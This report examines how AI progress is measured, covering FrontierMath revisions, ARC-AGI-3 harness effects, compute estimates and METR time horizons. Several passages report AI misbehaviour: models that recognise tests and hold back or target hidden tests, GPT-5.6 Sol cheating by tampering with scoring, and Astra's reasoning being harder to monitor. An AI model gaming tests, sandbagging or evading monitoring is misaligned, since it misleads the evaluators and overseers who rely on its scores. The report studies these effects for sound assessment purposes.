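Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models rank similarly on the two versions of FrontierMath but score higher on the new one. The increase varies considerably between models, so no single factor converts old scores to new ones. On Tier 4, Epoch AI reports a score of 20% for GPT-5 Pro on the corrected set, up from 13% in its earlier *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.5 rose from 35.4% to 72.5% in *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a comparison by the marketing agency Digital Applied. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts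 GPT-5.5's new score at about 75%.

The corrections may not fully explain GPT-5.5's increase. Its old score amounts to 17 of 48 private problems. The new version of Tier 4 has 41 private problems, of which at most 12 are corrected. If the model had kept all 17 successes and also solved every corrected problem, it would have reached 29 of 41, or 71%. Chance differences between runs, or a change in the test set-up, probably contributed too.

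Old and new scores can therefore be compared to rank models but not to measure progress. This affects the FrontierMath figures that international assessments have used. The United Nations panel's 88% for Tiers 1–3 must come from the corrected problems, because about 43% of the old ones were faulty and so high a score was hardly possible. GPT-5's 25% came from the original set. If correct answers to the faulty problems were simply marked wrong, GPT-5 would have scored about 44% on a sound test, and the gain between the two would be 44 points instead of 63. This estimate is rough, but it shows that a chart joining the two versions would considerably exaggerate recent progress. Epoch has since scored some older models on version 2, which provides a basis for joining the series properly.

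### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores on the same day and for the same games. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which uses features OpenAI designed for its models.

The two versions differ mainly in what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, so it has to work out much of the game again at every move. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, and condenses the history when it grows too long. ARC Prize ran both versions at six levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts.

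| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Effort made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter, but with the Standard harness the scores spanned 45 points, and the model did worse with low effort than with none. The effect of effort depends on the harness, so an assessment cannot correct for either by adding a fixed number of points.

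A harness also does not help every model equally. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in the standard test, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Clearing every level does not guarantee a score of 100%, since the benchmark also counts moves, but it does suggest that the standard score understated what the model could do.

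OpenAI's launch table set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% and mentioned the different harness only in a footnote. TNW, which at first repeated that comparison, points out that the like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%. The gain is very large either way, but it is 92 points in the mixed comparison and 55 on the Standard harness.

Some published scores also changed after the launch. According to TNW, the magazine Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's table and found that Claude Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Two assessments could have copied the table accurately on different dates and printed different scores.

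### How much a model may spend

Even with the same harness, a model usually does better if it can think for longer, try more than once or split the work among several copies of itself. The inference compute allowed per question has grown over the years, which may explain part of a rising trend in scores.

The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows how this can break a series. In November 2025, Epoch raised the allowance tenfold because models were increasingly running into the limit. It gave the benchmark a new version number and reran a selection of recent, high-performing models. The change was sensible, since the old limit had started to hide what the best models could do. But the models that Epoch did not rerun still have scores from the lower limit, which can make later progress look faster than it was.

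The number of attempts also affects the score. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, but not the same six. Counting every problem it solved in at least one run would give it eight, raising its score from 13% to 17%.

Differences in the set-up can outweigh a year of progress. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post from 2025, noted that OpenAI reported a score of 32% for o3-mini, while Epoch measured 11%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, a larger budget or a different selection of problems. Technical failures can also affect scores. In July 2025, connection errors affected 8 of the 48 Tier 4 problems in Epoch's test of Grok 4, and Epoch generally had to count those as wrong.

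OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* says that readers should generally not compare the company's latest safety scores directly with those in earlier reports, because its graders, datasets and policies change. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also replaced single scores with curves that show performance at several levels of effort. An assessment could use such curves to compare two models at the same budget, but it would have to decide whether to measure that budget in tokens, time or money. A fixed sum of money buys more computation each year as prices fall, while a fixed number of tokens favours models that reason concisely.

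### Models that recognise a test

A model that notices it is taking a test may behave differently from one that believes it is doing real work. If it recognises a share r of the test runs, its score is

observed score = (1 − r)p₁ + r·p₂

where p₁ is its success rate when it suspects nothing and p₂ its rate when it knows. Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time in ordinary use but holds back in tests it recognises and succeeds only 40% of the time. If r rises from 10% to 60% between two editions, the score falls from 58% to 48%, although the model can do exactly what it could before.

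Recognising a test can also raise a model's score. In the SWE-bench task with the unstated parameter, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning, "Hidden tests will check new behavior". It was trying to pass tests it could not see, which is not quite the same as solving the user's problem. GPT-5.6 Sol went further and cheated in some of METR's time-horizon runs. On safety tests, a model that behaves well only when it recognises the test would appear safer than it is.

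Testers usually check whether a model has recognised a test by reading its written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without saying so there. This check may also be getting less reliable. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that told the models to evade monitoring, though Astra still seemed to struggle to conceal its thinking on complex tasks. An assessment should therefore treat a low rate of visible recognition as weak evidence that the model did not recognise the test. It could also compare results from artificial tasks with results from ordinary use, where developers are willing to share them.

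### What the remedies cost

Keeping questions secret makes leaks less likely, although Akhtar and colleagues found no detectable difference in saturation between private and public tests. The secrecy is rarely complete. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath questions and can see all but 50 of them. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes. Anyone could inspect SWE-bench Pro, and one person with no special access found much the same problems as OpenAI did, whereas FrontierMath's errors remained for about a year and a half.

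Keeping questions secret can also make the results of an international assessment less precise. A tester who runs a private question on a developer's own servers reveals it to that developer. To protect the FrontierMath questions, Epoch AI ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 through another company, Fireworks. The connection failed so often that Epoch used a random sample of 100 problems instead of the full set, which widened the score's margin of error.

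Renewing the questions on a schedule avoids most leaks, as long as the new ones were written after each model was trained. But every new set differs somewhat in difficulty. If this year's questions are 5 points harder than last year's, a real gain of 5 points will not show in the scores. The organisers can correct for this by giving both sets to some of the same models, if those models are still available and were not trained on the older set.

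Unsolved problems have no published solution that could leak into training data. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 open conjectures and requires proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Every model gets the same problems and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, which leaves plenty of room to measure improvement. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* warns that some of the formal problem statements may still contain errors. Once someone publishes a proof, later models can learn it, so the organisers must either remove the problem or accept that later results may be contaminated.

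The most useful remedy for harness effects is to publish results from both a fixed reference harness and a best-effort one, as ARC Prize now does. The fixed harness allows consistent comparison between models and years. It will understate the capabilities of models that depend on features it lacks, and this error may grow as developers train their models to use those features. The best-effort result better shows what people can do with a model today, but its trend mixes progress in models with progress in the software around them. An assessment should label the two results clearly and calculate rates of change only from the fixed harness.

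Testing everything twice is expensive. ARC Prize's 12 runs of Astra cost about $360,000 in total, though the best results from the two harnesses together cost only about $45,000. An assessment with less money could run the reference harness itself and take the best-effort scores from developers, after checking a few. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) did something similar in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. It reproduced OpenAI's reported GPT-5.4 scores to validate its own set-up and documented the hardware it used.

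## Training compute

Training compute avoids most of these problems because it describes how a developer made a model, not how the model performed on a test. It has no maximum score, no questions that can leak and no harness. Its unit, the FLOP (one addition or multiplication), does not change from year to year. It is therefore a good measure of what developers put into their models, though a much less reliable measure of what the models can do. Outsiders also no longer know the figure for the newest models.

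### Two ways to count the operations

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database of AI models, describes two main methods. The first starts from the model's design. A language model contains parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each token it reads, it performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations again, which makes six in all:

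training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count toward training compute. A model with 2 trillion parameters, 500 billion of them active, would need the same compute for the same number of tokens.

The second method starts from the hardware:

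training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% partly because chips often have to wait for data. If 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second run at 40% utilisation for 90 days, they perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30% to 50%, which would give a range of 2.3 × 10^26 to 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP in this example. Outsiders usually lack at least one of the other figures too (the number of chips, their peak speed or the length of the run). Epoch prefers the first method when it has enough information.

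Operations are a slightly inconsistent unit of training compute because chips perform them faster on less precise numbers, and Epoch does not adjust for this. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A developer that switches to 8-bit training can therefore report twice the compute from the same chips in the same time, though the model may not learn twice as much.

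When a developer discloses too little for either method, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from benchmark scores, by comparing the model with others whose compute it knows. In tests on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-v2, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. Epoch advises analysts to exclude these estimates when studying how compute relates to benchmark scores, because the estimates already depend on an assumed relationship between the two.

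Epoch attaches one of three confidence labels to each estimate. "Confident" means Epoch is 90% sure that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. Epoch's example of a speculative estimate is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which gives a 90% range of 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Such errors matter much more over one year than over many. Suppose two models released a year apart differ in training compute by a factor of 5, and each estimate is accurate to within a factor of 3. If the two errors are independent, the estimated growth could easily be from 1.1 to 24 times. If the models were six years apart and compute grew 5 times each year, the same errors would put the estimated yearly growth between 3.9 and 6.5 times. Compute estimates can therefore support a long-term trend, but they can seldom show whether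 growth sped up last year.

### Growth since 2020, and the gap in 2026

Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020 (90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times), doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026. The older figure in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, 4.4 times a year since 2010, covers notable AI models of all kinds, so the difference between the two rates is not evidence of acceleration.

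xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, still has the largest training run Epoch knows of, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP stops in mid-2025 and gives no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither Epoch nor the developers appear to have published estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Two informal guesses come from LessWrong. *My picture of the present in AI* gives about 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* uses 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for what is probably Mythos 5. The first figure assumes a cluster equivalent to 200,000 H100s, 8-bit numbers, 40% utilisation and three months of training, so it is an estimate of what Anthropic could plausibly have used rather than a record of what it used.

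If the largest runs had continued to grow fivefold a year after Grok 4, the record in July 2026 would have been about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. An assessment should not present this extrapolation as a measurement. Bengio and colleagues consider continued growth technically feasible until around 2030, but it could slow sooner. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, and expects that compute could grow more slowly after 2027 if developers stop lengthening them.

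### Why the same compute buys more each year

Better training methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a developer can match this year's model next year with a third of the compute. Researchers agree that the requirement is falling fast, but not on how fast:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Models covered | What the estimate measures |
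|---|---|---|
| About 3 times | 2012–2023 | Improvements in pre-training only |
| About 6 times (range 1 to 50) | Leading models up to late 2025 | Improvement at the frontier |
| 16 to 60 times | 2023–2025 | How cheaply later models match earlier ones |

The lowest figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, which covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several similar figures, including a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about 4 times a year.

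*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability score fell by a factor of about 6 each year. The paper uses a statistical model to combine many benchmarks into one score, then compares models within families that share the same data and methods, where differences in score should come mainly from compute. In these families, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 points on average. Improvements that compute could not explain added 0.297 points a year at the frontier. The yearly reduction factor is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

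This result depends heavily on the figure of 0.168, which is an average over three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The yearly saving was about 5 times for the first generation, 4 times for the second, and 20 times for Llama 3.1, whose scores rose less with added compute. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference and were suspicious of the higher figure, but had no strong reason to exclude it.

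The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each of a dozen capability levels, the post tracks how the smallest amount of compute known to reach that level fell over time. The median decline was a factor of 16 per year, and a weighted average gave 57. Individual levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000, and some of the trend lines ran through only two or three models. One critic suspected that the result was driven by Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which used a lot of compute for their ability. Without them the median was still 16 and the weighted average was 44, so the critic withdrew that claim but still considered the method unreliable. MIRI's summary gives the post's forecast for the next year as a factor of 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

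Catching up can take much less compute than leading, because a follower can train on the leader's outputs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from and took only 3% of the compute. Such reductions are possible only after someone has built the larger model, so they are better evidence of how quickly capabilities spread than of how quickly the frontier advances. Developers may also have trained later models more directly for the benchmarks. The figure of 3 is probably too low for current models because it leaves out everything that happens after pre-training.

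Estimates in Epoch's survey range from 1.1× to 300× per year. The survey's own guess is 10× per year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

It may also be a mistake to look for a single yearly rate of efficiency gains. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most of the gains came from innovations that save more as compute increases. In one experiment, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Some of the gains that analysts credit to better methods would then come from larger training runs. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23, which is 100,000 times larger.

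### A better model from a smaller run

OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which it had released about six months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). This is plausible but inferred, because OpenAI has not published either figure. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09. That gap is about equal to a year of progress at the frontier, even though training compute very likely fell.

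Epoch attributes this to OpenAI shifting its effort from pre-training to post-training, particularly reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From about September 2024, new methods for training models to reason made post-training so effective that developers could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now performs as well as one that previously needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. The tenfold estimate is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

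Even a careful compute series may miss some of this. Epoch's database records fine-tuning of an existing model in a separate column, so a long stage of reinforcement learning may or may not appear in the main total, depending on how the developer describes it. It is also unclear, when a large model writes synthetic training data for a smaller one, whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger one.

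Training totals also exclude the compute a model uses when it runs, which can affect its scores. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores varied by 45 points because of reasoning effort alone.

GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. Epoch estimated that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than 3 times its training compute. If compute had grown 5 times a year, the trend for the largest runs, it would have increased about 56-fold over that period. The largest models were often no longer the best. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. METR has concluded that growth in compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

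Epoch predicted a return to the old pattern, with GPT-6 probably needing more compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned from an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that began at 1% of total training compute would soon account for most of it, and further increases would require larger training runs overall. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but nobody outside the company can check the prediction.

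### Effective compute and other substitutes

Researchers often try to account for better methods by using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency improves 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If efficiency instead improves 60-fold, effective compute grows 300-fold a year. After two years, the two estimates would differ by a factor of 400.

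A better estimate of efficiency would not solve the main problem, which is that effective compute is largely a capability score in disguise. In the model of Ho and colleagues, a model's capability C is

C = k × log(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the benefit of additional compute and b reflects the quality of the methods. Effective compute is F × e^(b/k), and its logarithm is exactly C/k. Anyone who plots it beside the capability index is plotting the same information twice. The conversion also adds uncertainty. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.55 points a year, which becomes growth of 26 times a year in effective compute if k is 0.168, but about 100 times with the value from Llama 3.1.

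Total development compute is a more useful alternative. It includes experiments and abandoned runs as well as the final training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that final runs make up less than half of research and development (R&D) compute spending at OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Total development compute probably rose between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, since Epoch estimates that OpenAI's R&D compute spending grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

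But the evidence for it is thin. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending because they were about to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange, while the OpenAI figures rely on projections reported in the press. The total also covers a whole company rather than one model, so analysts must decide which spending contributed to which release. Epoch matched each period of spending with models released a quarter later. Regular data may become easier to get. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the compute that five leading developers use for research, training and inference. An assessment could track these estimates from year to year, although a company's compute use can also rise because its experiments have become less productive.

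Installed chip capacity is easier for outsiders to observe, because large data centres are visible from space and chip makers report their sales. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. These rates apply to new capacity, not to the installed total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the total at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used under half. If their share increases, the compute used for frontier training can grow faster even as growth in world capacity slows.

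Chip counts also don't measure improvements in how efficiently companies run their models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Data on individual sites can remove some of the guesswork about training runs. The largest data centre Epoch knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Running all of it for 90 days at 40% utilisation would provide about 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP at 16-bit precision, about nine times the compute used to train Grok 4. A developer could exceed this by training for longer or linking several sites.

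### An input series and a legal threshold

The best reason to keep publishing training compute is that it helps explain changes in capability. If capability accelerates while compute grows at its usual rate, the likely causes are better methods, better data or more computation when models are used. This reasoning holds only if the compute figures are independent of the benchmarks, so the series must exclude values that Epoch inferred from benchmark scores. Compute figures also give governments a rough idea of what it costs to compete at the frontier.

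The missing values are a serious weakness because they are unevenly spread. Epoch has good estimates for openly available models such as Llama 3.1-405B and for several Chinese models, including GLM-4 and Pangu Ultra, but few for closed models from the leading American companies. A line through the remaining points could show a slowdown at the frontier in years when developers had only stopped disclosing their figures, so an assessment should leave those years blank.

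Some laws use compute as a stand-in for capability because developers can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities that justify extra obligations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed this threshold by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Its median forecast for 10^26 FLOP is 81 models.

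The compute needed to reach a given capability is falling. If it drops sixfold a year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2024 would take only about 3 × 10^23 in 2026. The presumption would then cover a growing number of models that are no longer exceptional, but miss models trained with less compute that are as capable as those it was written for. Regulators would have to designate the missed models on other grounds.

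One alternative in the same paper is a threshold that moves with the largest training run. It would keep the number of regulated models lower, but regulators would need to know the size of that run. If developers had to report the size of their training runs to regulators in confidence, an international assessment could fill the gap that opened in 2026 by publishing the yearly maximum without naming the model.

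## The length of task a model can complete

The time horizon measures what a model can do, in hours of skilled human work, whereas training compute measures what developers put into it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. Both international assessments use METR's charts.

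According to METR's summary of the work, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with single steps. If so, longer tasks are generally harder, and task length can serve as a scale of difficulty. Since tasks can last seconds or weeks, METR could place models from 2019 and 2026 on one chart, whereas no ordinary benchmark has stayed informative for that long.

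### How METR arrives at a number

METR starts by choosing tasks. Its Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1) suite has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. The shortest take people seconds and the longest about 30 hours. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one in which programmers must match payments across time zones and currencies. Experts needed 23 hours and 37 minutes on average. METR keeps most of the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them.

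It then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. A task typically gets about four attempts. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the other times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

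Next, METR tries out each model on a small separate set of tasks, chooses a suitable harness and fixes technical faults. The model then makes six independent attempts at every task in the main suite, within a limit on tokens and time. Because METR fits the harness to the model, its results are closer to best-effort scores than to scores from a fixed harness. Some of the improvement over the years will therefore have come from changes to the harness.

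Some attempts pass without doing the task, for example by tampering with the scoring program. METR looks for such cheating with keyword searches, language models and manual checks, and several reviewers decide whether to change the score of a flagged run. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

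P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. Each doubling of t reduces the logarithm of the odds of success by β. METR fits h and β separately for each model and gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks.

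Claude Opus 4.5 makes a useful example. On METR's original suite, its horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two points are enough to recover the whole curve. At 80% success, the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The two horizons differ by log₂(289/27), or 3.42 doublings. Dividing 1.386 by 3.42 gives a β of about 0.41, and the formula then predicts the success rate at any other length:

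| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The model's chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer, and is only roughly halved between a one-hour task and a sixteen-hour task. So although its horizon is almost five hours, the model will fail many one-hour tasks and complete some that take a person two working days. The horizon is therefore not a boundary between tasks the model can do and tasks it can't.

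### What a five-hour horizon does not mean

The hours in a five-hour horizon measure how long a person took to do the task, not how long a model can work unsupervised. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error. A model with a five-hour horizon might therefore need only an hour for a five-hour task. A long running time also doesn't imply a long horizon, since a model that runs all weekend without finishing anything useful could have a horizon of minutes.

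METR wants tasks whose parts depend on each other, such as repairing a complex system in which each fix uncovers another fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't add up to a longer task, because a thousand people could each take one.

METR compares models with capable professionals who have never seen the code they work on, and who need longer than an employee who knows the project well. METR thinks its human times are probably too long for this reason. A model with an eight-hour horizon may therefore save an experienced employee much less than eight hours.

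The 50% is also an average across tasks, not a model's chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded in every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian find that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Repeating a task therefore adds less information than the number of runs suggests, and METR can improve its estimates more by adding tasks than by adding attempts.

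Finally, the horizon applies only to the kind of task in the suite. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A horizon is therefore meaningful only when the kind of task is stated, as in "five hours on software tasks".

### Why hours run out too

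The time a task takes people has no upper limit, but the suite limits how long a horizon METR can measure. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs shorter tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, according to METR (2026). The original suite had 14.

Such a suite can reveal little about a very capable model, as the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 showed in February 2026. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2 two months earlier, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or about 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months. The estimate is consistent with a sudden acceleration or with none, and METR's David Rein stressed publicly that the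 measurement was extremely noisy.

In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the TH1.1 suite. The horizon has therefore saturated much as a benchmark does, but saturation shows up as a widening confidence interval instead of a score near 100%. This is harder to notice on a chart because the central estimate can keep rising when it is no longer very informative.

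Using the 80% horizon postpones the problem. For many models, the 50% horizon is 5 or 6 times as long as the 80% horizon, and for Opus 4.5 it is almost 11 times as long. If horizons double every four months, the 80% horizon would reach a given length 9 to 14 months after the 50% horizon. In the version of METR's chart in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of 4 hours, still well within the range of the suite. The axis of the United Nations panel's chart ends at four hours, which is long enough for that figure but not for the best 50% horizon, which had already passed four hours in 2025. The panel therefore probably plotted the 80% horizon, which would make its chart comparable with the one in the Safety Report.

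Timing people on long tasks also takes a lot of professional work. Four attempts at a 30-hour task take 120 hours, and four at a 200-hour task would take 800. Many people will give up or fail, which leaves even fewer valid times. As the tasks get longer, METR will have to rely more on estimates of how long people would take.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to test how much errors in the human times matter. METR treats each human time as exact, although it may rest on a few successful attempts or on a guess. Including this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the people who succeed tend to be the faster ones. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor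 of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

This is good news for an annual assessment of the pace of progress. But METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this. Stronger people would finish faster than a typical professional, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are, which would affect the trend. If this halved the recorded length of the longest tasks and left the short ones unchanged, ten measured doublings over the whole period would actually be eleven.

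### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating by the model can make a horizon ambiguous even when the suite has enough long tasks. METR calculated three incompatible values for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

How testers count cheating can greatly change a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model attempts many eight-hour tasks, completing 40% honestly, passing 20% by cheating and failing 40%. Its success rate is 40% if testers count cheating as failure, 60% if they count it as success, and 50% if they leave out the runs with cheating (40 of every 80 remaining runs). With the β of Opus 4.5, these rates imply horizons of about 4, 16 and 8 hours respectively. The highest horizon is four times the lowest, a difference of two doublings, even though the model's behaviour is the same.

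Each of the three rules can bias the estimate. Counting cheating as failure will understate what the model can do if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success treats a trick as programming skill. Leaving out the runs with cheating assumes that the model cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining runs will overstate what it can do.

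For a series, it is probably best to count cheating as failure every year and publish the share of runs affected. The horizon then describes work that a user could accept. A sharp rise in cheating would still lower the horizon, but readers could see the cause from the published share.

### The update of November 2026

METR responded to the shortage of difficult tasks with a new set, TH2. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The post covers public models and the capabilities that could speed up AI research and development. It continues to report the time horizon and adds an index, MCI, which has its own statistical model.

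METR estimates that the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite. More of the new tasks are also open-ended. The models continued to improve exponentially on work that a program can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

When task times are estimated, errors that differ between old and new tasks can distort the trend. Suppose the estimates are correct for the old tasks but twice the time people need for the new ones. As models move from the old tasks to the new, their measured horizons will gain one doubling that doesn't reflect progress in AI. At a doubling time of four months, that would look like four extra months of progress. If it all appeared within one year, that year would show four doublings instead of three, and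 the doubling time would seem to be three months. Once all the frontier models are being measured on the new tasks, the error would affect the level of the horizons but not their growth rate.

METR also included tasks that depend on judgement, where the models did less well. In one, the models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

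Models made some progress at designing evaluations, however. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful to METR's own staff. The two ratings are ordinal, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of progress to compare with the doubling time on software tasks.

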